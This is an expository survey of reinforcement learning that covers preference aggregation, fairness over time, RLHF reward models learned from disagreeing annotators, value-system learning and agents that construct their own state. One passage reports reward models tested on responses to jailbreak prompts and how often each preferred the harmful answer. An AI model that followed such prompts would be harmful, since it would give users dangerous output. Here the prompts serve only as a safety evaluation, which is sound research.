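A full reservoir in May is good for farmers, who will need the water in July, but bad for the town below the dam, because it leaves no room for floodwater. Each group could have its own value function. But the dam's operator can follow only one policy at a time, so someone has to combine the groups' values into one ranking of policies. The combined ranking may have no Bellman equation, even if each group's own ranking has one.

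### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

The best argument for adding up people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a few plausible conditions leave no alternative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to policies in an MDP. Each person's preferences between lotteries must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so must society's. The only link between them is Pareto indifference, which means that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too. Society's value for a lottery $p$ is then

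$$V_{\Sigma}(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

where $V_i$ is person $i$'s value, $c$ is a constant, and the weights $w_i$ are the same for every state and policy.

The proof starts with two lotteries that give each person the same value. Everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's value can therefore depend only on the list of personal values. Mixing any two lotteries half and half gives each person the average of their values for the two. Because society maximises expected utility, its value for the mixture must also be the average of its values for the two. The function from personal values to society's value therefore preserves averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

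If everyone has the same discount factor, the ordinary Bellman equation holds for society, with the weighted sum of people's rewards as its reward. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them violates one of Harsanyi's conditions.

Pareto indifference is weak enough to allow negative weights. Pitis chose it because society may want the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. A stronger condition, under which society prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, makes all the weights positive. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, so it can fail if the farmers and the town disagree about how likely a flood is.

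Peter Diamond objected to the independence axiom in 1967. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and have equal weights. Giving it to the first patient, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all have the same weighted sum, so society must be indifferent among them. Many people, however, think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of the axiom can reply that receiving a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism. A utility function can then reward the fair draw, but the agent's state has to record whether a draw was held.

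### Arrow's theorem and the units of utility

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave the zero and unit of each person's utility arbitrary, so Bob's utilities could run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 and describe the same preferences. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, switching Bob to the larger scale makes him count a hundred times as much. To choose weights, society has to decide how a gain for Alice compares with a gain for Bob, which cannot be inferred from either person's choices.

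Society could try to avoid the comparison by using only people's rankings. Suppose three people rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, which no value function can represent, because A's value would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every other voting rule has some comparable defect. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule turns any set of personal rankings into a consistent ranking for society. The rule must then violate at least one of these conditions:

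- If everyone prefers A to B, so does society.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A and B, and not on what they think of C.
- No single person's preferences always decide society's.

Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns one given set of personal preferences and does not specify the weights. Amartya Sen later showed that replacing rankings with utilities does not remove Arrow's problem if different people's utilities still cannot be compared.

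A common solution is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then add them up. If the only options are A, which Alice prefers, and B, which Bob prefers, the result is a tie. If we add an option C that Bob hates, his rescaled utilities might become 1 for B, 0.9 for A and 0 for C, while Alice gives 1 to A and 0 to both others. A now wins by 1.9 to 1, although neither person has changed their mind about A and B. A designer who uses this method therefore influences the outcome by choosing which options to include.

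### When people differ in patience

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, a sum of value functions may have no Bellman equation, because people may differ in patience. If two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the average of their value functions gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.7 and a reward two steps away a weight of $(0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53$. A single discount factor of 0.7 would give the second reward a weight of 0.49. The average's discount factor from one step to the next rises from 0.7 to about 0.76 and then 0.81, and it approaches 0.9 because the impatient person's weight on distant rewards shrinks faster than the patient person's.

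Pitis shows what can go wrong with an agent that has two objectives, work and play. At each step it either works or plays. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the values of the two objectives.

| Plan | Total value now |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
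| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it again decides to play that day and start work the next. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. The two objectives could also belong to two people who share a household robot.

Pitis proves that no choice of discount can prevent this, even one that varies with the state and action. Suppose Alice is indifferent between two plans for tomorrow and Bob prefers the first by an amount $d$. By Harsanyi's theorem, society prefers it tomorrow by $w_B d$, where $w_B$ is Bob's weight. Seen from today, Bob's preference shrinks to $\gamma_B d$ and Alice is still indifferent, so society's preference is $w_B \gamma_B d$. If society had its own Bellman equation with a discount $\gamma_\Sigma$, its preference today would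 also be $\gamma_\Sigma w_B d$, so $\gamma_\Sigma$ must equal $\gamma_B$. By the same reasoning, applied to two plans between which only Bob is indifferent, $\gamma_\Sigma$ must equal Alice's discount. Society can therefore satisfy all the conditions only if Alice and Bob are equally patient.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor and divides it by society's:

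$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_{\Sigma}}$$

In the example, with society's discount set to 1 for simplicity, the weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. On the second day, playing is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and working is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so the agent starts work as planned. The reward for playing now depends on how much time has passed, so it is no longer Markov on the original state. Adding each person's current weight to the state fixes this. It is a case of the state augmentation that Rosas and colleagues describe, and it requires only one extra number per person. If the discount factors are constant, a step counter is enough, because the number of steps determines every weight.

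However, the repair makes the agent follow the plan it had at the start. After ten steps, the weight on the patient objective relative to the impatient one has grown about 357-fold. Pitis objects that, when a policy lasts for generations, people should not be stuck carrying out their ancestors' preferences. He proposes "historical discounting", in which each update also moves the weights partway back to the current generation's own.

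Pitis tests it on a version of the example in which people gradually come to value occasional play. An agent that ignores past weights plays for five steps and then every ten steps, which is worth 2.635 by the first generation's standards. An agent that keeps 90% of the old weights at each update plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.105. Obeying the first generation completely is worth 3.200, so with this second agent the first generation loses only about 3% by letting later generations change the plan. Pitis leaves open how to choose society's own discount because he regards it as a moral question.

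### Fairness over time

A weighted sum can favour a policy that leaves some people with almost nothing. Two popular alternatives are Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's utilities, and generalised Gini welfare, which sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight. The table compares them for two people, with Gini weights of 0.75 for the worse off and 0.25 for the better off.

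| Returns to the two people | Sum | Nash welfare | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 13 | 3.46 | 3.75 |
| 7 and 4 | 11 | 5.29 | 4.75 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Each criterion selects a different policy. Nash welfare also avoids part of the problem of comparing people, because multiplying the first person's returns by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the choice of zero still matters. Adding 10 to each of the first person's returns changes the products to 22, 68 and 75. The third policy's equal returns of 5 and 5 become 15 and 5, and it now has the highest product. Gini welfare needs a common zero and a common unit because it depends on who is worse off.

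Both are non-linear functions of the totals, so the fair action depends on what each person has already received. Suppose a machine can serve one of two people in each of two rounds, and each service is worth 1. If it cannot remember the first round, the best it can do is toss a coin each time. Half the time, one person gets both services and the Nash welfare is 0, so the expected Nash welfare is one half. A machine that remembers whom it served can always serve the other person next and get 1. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with $n$ users in which no policy without memory can exceed $1/n$, while a policy that changes over time gets 1.

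The same paper introduces Welfare Q-learning, which differs from ordinary Q-learning in two major ways:

1. The table stores a vector for each state and action, with an estimate of the future reward for each person, and the learning update is non-linear.
2. During an episode, the agent keeps a running total of the discounted reward that each person has received. It adds the estimates to these totals and takes the action with the highest welfare.

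The paper proves that the table still converges. In its experiments, both the non-linear updates and the use of past rewards were crucial to high expected Nash welfare.

The table is small, with 400 numbers for 20 states, 2 actions and 10 people. But it stores only one estimate of the future for each state and action, and the best way to continue may depend on what each person has already received, so convergence does not guarantee the best policy. An exact solution can add each person's running total to the state, as in the earlier problems with several objectives. But if each total has 11 possible levels, ten people turn each original state into about 26 billion states. A fair policy for a city's reservoir would therefore have to treat people as members of a few groups, and the agent could not detect unfairness within a group.

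Some theoretical guarantees exist for simpler problems. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites one for Nash welfare in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and there are no states to plan through. Regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The paper also describes generalised Gini welfare as a recent proposal for choosing policies in MDPs with several agents.

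### One reward model for people who disagree

So far, the designer has known everyone's utilities. In practice, developers often learn them from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses from a chatbot and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

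$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

where $u$ is the score. The formula has no place for the annotator, so it treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's judgement.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree, such a model ranks each response by its Borda count, the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random.

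In the main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, is a small nuisance to the majority and very important to the rest. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons go against the information, so the reward model scores it about 1.39 lower than the alternative, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

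More data of the same kind would not help. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but everyone would make the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no deterministic method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The learned ranking is correct in the special case where disagreement adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

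Borda count also violates Arrow's second condition. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time. B has the higher average, 70% against 60%, so the reward model scores B highest even though most annotators prefer A to B. If C were not in the data, A would win. The majority can also make A win by falsely claiming to rank the responses ACB, which lowers B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

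Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. The mathematics resembles that of distributional reinforcement learning, but the spread comes from differences between people or criteria rather than from chance in the environment. A wide spread is a warning to the developer that some hidden factor affects the comparisons.

They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data did not show the model which standard applied to each comparison. They then gave the model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

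| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, ranked by a very low score in the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when each response was ranked by a score near the bottom of its range, so that it had to do well on both criteria. This rule suits harmful answers better than the Pell Grant example. If the low scores there reflect the view of people who find the information a nuisance, the rule would give those people even more weight. The experiment measured only the reward model's preferences, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on it.

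### Learning the value systems of groups

A pluralistic method keeps people's disagreements separate instead of averaging them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clustering method from MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 approach to training on diverse preferences. It assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. A "grounding" scores each option on each value, for example a train journey on comfort. A "value system" is a set of positive weights on the values that add up to 1. A society's value system consists of one shared grounding, several sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those sets.

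Three measures determine how good such a description is:

- *Coherence* is the share of people's judgements about single values, such as which of two routes is more comfortable, that the grounding reproduces.
- *Representativeness* is the share of people's overall choices that their group's weights reproduce.
- *Conciseness* is how often the two most similar groups disagree about a choice.

The algorithm puts coherence first and then looks for a high ratio of conciseness to the share of choices it predicts incorrectly. It alternates between assigning each person to the group that best predicts their choices and retraining the neural networks and weights. If coherence drops below the best level so far, a growing penalty pushes it back up. To avoid getting stuck, the algorithm keeps several solutions in memory and occasionally changes one at random, for example by adding or removing a group.

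Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards works less well than learning them together, because people's judgements fix only the order of the scores on each value. Suppose option 1 scores (1, 0) on two values, option 2 scores (0, 1), and option 3 lies between them on both. Scores of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) for option 3 match those judgements equally well. If someone ranks the options 1, 2, 3, the first grounding reproduces that ranking with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. No weights reproduce it with the second, because option 3's weighted score then always lies between the other two. In the train experiment, learning in two stages reproduced 75.0% of choices with one group, compared with 80.7% for joint learning.

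The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times, making 3,492 choices in total. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. With three groups, averaged over ten runs, they found the following:

| Main weight | Average number of people | Choices reproduced |
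|---|---|---|
| Comfort (0.92) | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time (0.70), with some comfort (0.26) | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost (0.89) | 38 | 81.6% |

Overall representativeness was 84.5%, and conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar groups disagreed on about 43% of choices. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that cared about cost, compared with 8% overall. The algorithm had no data on the purpose of anyone's journey, so this is good evidence that the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

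The perfect coherence score of 1.0 is less impressive. The travellers never said which routes were more comfortable. The researchers defined comfort themselves, as fewer changes and shorter intervals between trains, so the score shows only that the networks learned this definition. In 28% of the comparisons, one route was better on only one of these counts, and the definition didn't settle which route was more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the algorithm used this freedom to fit people's choices, which may be why comfort received almost all the weight when there was only one group. The learned measure of comfort may therefore partly reflect something else.

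The measures did not determine the number of groups either. Two groups had the best ratio but reproduced only 81.5% of choices, so the researchers chose three. The running time on a laptop rose from about 1.4 hours for two groups to about 5 hours for twelve.

An ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's choices without named values, reproduced 96.4% of those choices. Its coherence was around 0.5 or lower, so its scores could not be explained in terms of time, cost and comfort. Part of its advantage may come from memorising choices, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values.

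### From choices to policies

In February 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequential problems. The grounding becomes the reward vector described earlier, with one component per value. The algorithm starts from a fixed set of comparisons. It then trains policies by envelope Q-learning, and a random sample of people regularly compares new courses of action, first by each value and then by their overall preferences. After each round, the algorithm revises the rewards, weights and groups.

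They tested it on two simulated societies. In one, 15 agents disagreed on how firefighters should balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 agents weighed a car's progress against pedestrian safety and comfort. The main baseline was PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns several objectives from preferences but does not look for groups.

| Test on comparisons not used in training | PbMORL | New algorithm |
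|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: average coherence | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Car: representativeness | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: average coherence | 76.1% | 83.9% |

In the firefighter test, the earlier method, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without further queries, still reproduced 91.5% of overall choices. But the policies trained on its rewards performed badly, with a worst shortfall in utility of about 46.7, compared with 0.17 for the new algorithm. A reward can predict people's choices well and still be a poor training goal, because training leads the agent into situations that the comparisons did not cover.

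The new algorithm has weaknesses too. In the firefighter test, only 47% of the groups' weights led to policies exactly on the true Pareto front, although the others came close. Sometimes two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy. The simulated agents also combined their values by weighted sums, as the algorithm assumes, so the tests cannot show how well it would work for people who combine theirs differently. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn the values of individual agents from their behaviour or comparisons, again in simulation and with linear weights. For the society model, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave non-linear and context-dependent value systems to future work.

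These methods postpone the problem of aggregation by learning separate value systems. That is enough when each group can have its own outcome, as when a booking service offers each group of travellers a different route. But when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether a dam stores water for farmers or releases it for a town, someone still has to weigh the groups against each other and faces the difficulties that Harsanyi and Arrow identified.

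The groups may have less to disagree about once they have examined their own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. Any gain for one looks like a loss for the other until they discover that the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker only the rind, so both can have everything they care about. London and Mohseni model this as splitting an option into more precise versions. If someone values "divide the orange" at 5, and then realizes it has two equally likely versions worth 8 and 2, the average is still 5, but that person can now aim for the version worth 8.

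They prove that, under fairly general conditions, such refinement is expected to benefit both sides in bargaining. It does not guarantee a benefit, and people who examine their values may find that they really do want the same thing. A learning algorithm that starts from a fixed list of values can find the arborist and the baker's solution only if the list already distinguishes seeds from rind.

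## When the agent must build its own state

A delivery robot reads an address at its depot and later has to turn left or right at a fork. If it has no memory, the fork looks the same whichever address it read, so its observation is not a Markov state. Earlier remedies mostly added something to a state that the designer had supplied. Harutyunyan and colleagues consider agents that must construct their own state, and propose a second principle for them alongside maximising reward.

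A robot that treats its view of the fork as a state will find that left is correct half the time and learn a value of 0.5 for both turns. The Bellman equation averages over the information the robot is missing as if it were random. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, reports that Q-learning works well under small departures from the Markov property but can oscillate forever in some simple environments. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) describes a corridor task in which several states look alike. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even when the corridor was very short, while a modified version quickly found the best policy.

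### What a note is worth

Now suppose the robot can spend one step at the depot writing the address on a label that it will see at the fork. The fork is one step from the depot, a correct turn earns 1, a wrong turn earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Leaving immediately is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Writing the label first is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if the robot can read it.

A robot that has not yet learned what the label means still turns at random, so writing is worth only 0.405, less than leaving at once. Writing is better than leaving only if the label raises the chance of a correct turn above about 56%. The robot therefore has no reason to write until it can read the label, but it cannot learn to read without writing. Here, a few random attempts would solve the problem. But if writing a legible label took one particular sequence of ten actions, with four options at each step,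 random exploration would produce it about once in a million attempts.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh contrasted "spatial" acts, which arrange the surroundings, with planning a sequence of steps in time. He and Paul Maglio also distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring an agent closer to its goal, from epistemic actions, which make the problem easier to think about. Their example was Tetris, in which even expert players rotate falling pieces on the screen more than necessary instead of rotating them mentally.

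Harutyunyan and colleagues also draw on the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In its main example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. His notebook serves the same purpose as her memory. Even someone with a good memory can do better by writing things down, as in long arithmetic, although it takes more steps.

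### The argument for a second principle

The argument has five steps:

1. Bellman value presupposes a state that is enough to predict the future. An agent that has one only needs to find the best course through it.
2. Many agents have no such state. What they can perceive and predict depends partly on what they do, so their actions also shape the state.
3. Tidying a workspace or writing a note earns no reward at the time. Any benefit comes later, and the connection is hard to learn because the Bellman equation treats missing information as noise.
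4. An agent may discover such habits through luck and averaging, but the standard model gives it no reliable way to do so.
5. Without a Markov state, therefore, maximising reward is not enough for learning intelligent behaviour, and the agent needs another principle.

As further evidence, Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning systems routinely include auxiliary objectives, which are extra training targets that improve the agent's internal representation. They accept that tidying should eventually increase reward, but they claim that this increase does not explain what drives the tidying.

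The robot example supports the first four steps, but the fifth could mean either that a learner needs help beyond the reward signal or that it needs another goal. The argument gives good reason to accept the first reading and less reason to accept the second. Slow learning is a defect in the value function as a tool, but it does not show that expected return is the wrong goal. Expected return is higher for writing the label (0.81) than for leaving at once (0.45), even before the robot has learned anything.

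One could instead explain notes as a way to reduce thinking, and include a penalty for thinking in the reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that the agent would have to perceive all these penalties, and that working out how much to think also takes thought, which could lead to an infinite regress. But a designer can stop the regress with a fixed rule, such as always writing down any number longer than seven digits. The objection therefore counts against calculating the penalties exactly, but a design can still take them into account.

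### Coherence as a fit between agent and environment

Harutyunyan and colleagues call their second principle coherence, by which they mean a drive towards a "resonant coupling" between the agent and its environment. The agent's ways of responding should fit the environment as it appears to the agent, so a desk arranged for one person may be incoherent for another. They call the principle constitutive because a good fit is part of what makes it possible to pursue reward at all. In a Markov world, the agent has this fit without having to work for it.

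They replace real numbers with complex ones rather than make coherence an additional reward, which the agent would have to trade off against the others. A complex number $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$, can be pictured as an arrow that reaches $a$ units across and $b$ units up. Its size is the length of the arrow, and its phase is the angle at which the arrow points.

In a simple value function, the value of an action is a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the features as the environment's side of the relationship and the weights as the agent's side. If a feature $\phi$ and a weight $w$ are both complex, with phases $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_w$, they multiply as follows:

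$$w^*\phi = |w||\phi|\big[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i\sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)\big]$$

The bars denote size, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the weight's phase. If the weight has size 2 and the feature has size 3, the product depends on the phase difference:

| Phase difference | Real part | Imaginary part |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 |
| 60° | 3 | 5.20 |
| 180° | −6 | 0 |

The real part is value in the usual sense, which the agent still tries to maximise. The imaginary part represents "epistemic torque", the agent's unresolved confusion about its situation. When the phases differ by 60°, the real value is half its maximum. An agent that aligns them, by changing either its weights or the way it represents the environment, raises the real value from 3 to 6. Tidying would then increase value as soon as it improved the fit, without waiting for a later reward.

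The agent that Harutyunyan and colleagues propose is meant to gain by resolving confusion, so it has a reason to seek some out. They distinguish this from simply minimising the imaginary part, since an agent that only avoided surprise might stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. They also hypothesise that coherence generalises the Markov property, in the sense that the agent can predict what matters to it without consulting the past whenever the imaginary part is zero.

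### What the formula leaves open

The paper contains no algorithm, theorem or experiment, and Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the full technical development to later work. They have even changed where the complex numbers go, from the reward function in an earlier abstract to the features, weights and value in the finished paper.

Harutyunyan and colleagues admit that their proposal "disturbs the usual Bellman mechanics". When the value rises from 3 to 6, the agent has received no reward and need not expect any more than before. If its true expected return is 3, then 6 is a wrong prediction, and temporal-difference learning would push it back down. The researchers answer that the usual mechanics do not strictly apply to changing, non-Markov representations anyway. The conflict arises because value can now increase without any change in expected reward, not because the values are complex.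 For a fixed policy in an MDP, a Bellman equation with complex rewards still has exactly one solution, by the same contraction argument as for real rewards.

The other admission is that complex numbers have no natural order. Neither $3 + 5.2i$ nor $4 + i$ is the larger, so the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation is undefined. Harutyunyan and colleagues consider this fortunate, because the maximum is a major source of instability in learning. But the agent still has to choose. It could compare only the real parts, but the real part of $w^*\phi$ is

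$$\mathrm{Re}(w)\,\mathrm{Re}(\phi) + \mathrm{Im}(w)\,\mathrm{Im}(\phi)$$

which is an ordinary value function with two real features in place of one complex feature. Any advantage would have to come from a learning rule that makes use of the imaginary part, and nobody has yet written that rule for coherence.

The formula also doesn't connect phase to missing information. The robot's ordinary estimate of 0.5 at the fork is real, so its imaginary part is zero even though the robot doesn't know which way to turn. The imaginary part is also zero at 180°, where the fit is as bad as possible. With two features, phase differences of 60° and −60° cancel to give a real total, although neither feature fits its weight. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention standard coefficients for measuring alignment across many features but do not choose one. They also make a small error in the limiting case of a perfect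 fit, which they write as $w = \phi^*$. Their formula already reverses the weight's phase, so the intended product, $|w|^2$, requires $w = \phi$.

### Beliefs in place of states

The standard reply is that a Bellman equation always returns if the agent uses its beliefs as its state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the true state is hidden and the agent receives an observation $o$, which has probability $O(o|s')$ in state $s'$. The agent's belief $b$ gives a probability to each hidden state. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates its belief to

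$$b'(s') \propto O(o|s') \sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

and the optimality equation becomes

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o|b,a)\,V^*(b')\Big]$$

This equation gives epistemic actions a value without a separate principle. Suppose nobody told the robot the address, but it can use a step at the fork to call the depot. If it believes that left is correct with probability $p$, turning now is worth the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and calling first is worth 0.9. The robot should call unless it is already at least 90% sure which way to turn. All of the call's value comes from the later reward.

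However, belief states are hard to use. *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021) notes that beliefs take continuous values, so tabular Q-learning has to be modified. Even if the agent rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, 20 hidden states allow about 20 million different beliefs. The agent also needs a model of the hidden states and of its own sensors to update its beliefs.

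Harutyunyan and colleagues object that this approach assumes a perfect Markov state that exists independently of the agent. But the agent can instead use its full history, which contains only its own observations and actions and always satisfies Condition D of Rosas and colleagues. Harutyunyan and colleagues consider such a history a backward-looking ideal, and are more interested in how an agent acts to make its situation easier to handle.

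In the label example, a robot with exact beliefs never forgets the address, so it should leave at once, for a value of 0.9. Writing the label would waste a step. Belief states restore the Bellman equation by giving the robot memory, but the label was useful because the robot had none. A robot without memory can get at most 0.81. Expected return still identifies its best policy, as long as we compare only policies it can carry out, but the Bellman equation on beliefs describes a more capable robot.

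### Bonuses for information

Designers already have several ways to help an agent build a state, such as adding an auxiliary objective that trains its memory directly. One such objective compares two ways of estimating value that agree when the state is Markov and usually disagree when it is not. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the agent's memory lacks something. Providing that sign is much of the imaginary part's purpose, and this objective does it using only real numbers.

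An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty. The bonus can distort its choices, a concern Harutyunyan and colleagues have about any added reward. Suppose the robot at the fork is 95% sure of the way and gets a bonus of 0.2 per bit of information. Calling the depot would give it about 0.29 bits on average, which raises the value of the call from 0.9 to about 0.957. The robot would call, although turning at once has a higher expected return. Even with the bonus, the credit for writing a note comes late, because the robot learns nothing new by writing down an address it has just read. It gains information later, when it reads the label at the fork.

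Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, replaces rewards with a probability distribution over outcomes that the agent is built to expect. Rosas and colleagues show how to convert rewards into such a distribution by giving an outcome with return $u$ a probability proportional to $e^u$. If there are two possible outcomes, with returns of 0 and 1, their probabilities are 27% and 73%. They also relate active inference to the "soft" Bellman equation, which penalizes an agent for departing from a default policy. The usual planning objective in active inference includes expected information gain, which gives the agent a reason to leave the dark room. Anyone developing coherence into an algorithm would need to show what it adds to active inference. Notes may be the best place to look for an advantage, because the credit for writing them also arrives late under active inference.

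### Complex memories and visible trails

Complex-valued reinforcement learning is about twenty years old. *Complex-Valued Reinforcement Learning* (Hamagami, Shibuya and Shimada, 2006) proposed an algorithm in which the "coherence" of complex values represents the context of the agent's behaviour. In this line of work, the phase changes as the agent moves, and the agent picks the action whose value best matches an internal reference, so two situations that look alike can lead to different actions. *Swinging up Acrobot using Complex-Valued Reinforcement Learning* (Shibuya, Shimada and Hamagami, 2007) used the method to swing up a two-jointed pendulum when the agent could observe only the joint angles. Unlike the 2026 proposal, these papers include an algorithm and an experiment, but they use phase as a form of memory rather than as a second principle of behaviour.

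The same is true of *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026). They gave agents a recurrent memory made of complex numbers, which preserves information over long sequences, and tested it on seven partially observable tasks. In the smaller version of RockSample, where a rover has to identify good rocks with a noisy sensor, their best agent earned about twice as much as two baselines, one of which used the auxiliary objective that compares value estimates. On a simulated running task, all methods performed about equally. The size of the gain is uncertain because they averaged most results over only five runs and tuned their own agents' settings while taking the baselines' settings from an existing benchmark. Their main agents pass the real and imaginary parts of the memory to an ordinary value function as separate real inputs, and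 still maximise reward.

As of early October 2026, *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* seems to have received no published reply. Ho (2026) also uses the word "coherence" in *Density-Matrix Reinforcement Learning*, but in the sense used in quantum information theory, and proves that these coherences do not affect the expected return in an ordinary MDP.

The most relevant experiment appeared before the conference, in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether agents that only maximise reward can use their surroundings as memory. The paper defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier, as footprints guarantee that somebody walked by. It proves that you can remove at least one observation from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about the next observation.

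The agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal worth 1, with no other reward. Without a visible path, simple Q-learning agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal. With the shortest path marked on the ground, much smaller agents reached the goal reliably, and one with 16 weights outperformed one with 64 that had no path. That comparison is a weak test, because the larger agent could not reach the goal. Smaller agents also saw a smaller part of the image, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of field of view.

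In a further test, the agents left a fading trail as they moved. The trail significantly reduced the capacity they needed at only one of the sizes tested, which is weak evidence. Still, nobody rewarded the agents for following paths or told them what the trails meant, so agents can learn to read marks in the environment through ordinary value learning. They didn't have to learn to make the marks, because they left a trail wherever they went and never had to give up a step to do it. Martin and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn to make such marks on purpose.

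## Whether people and animals have values of this kind

An engineer can give an artificial agent a value function and enlarge it when a task requires it. Whether people and animals have anything like one is an empirical question, and the answer matters to anyone who hopes to teach a program what people care about by estimating their value functions.

### Dopamine and the spread of rewards

The best-known evidence comes from the monkeys whose dopamine neurons behaved like the error term in temporal-difference learning. On the standard interpretation, every neuron compares the reward with the same prediction, which is the average reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) tested whether the neurons instead use different predictions that together represent the whole distribution of rewards.

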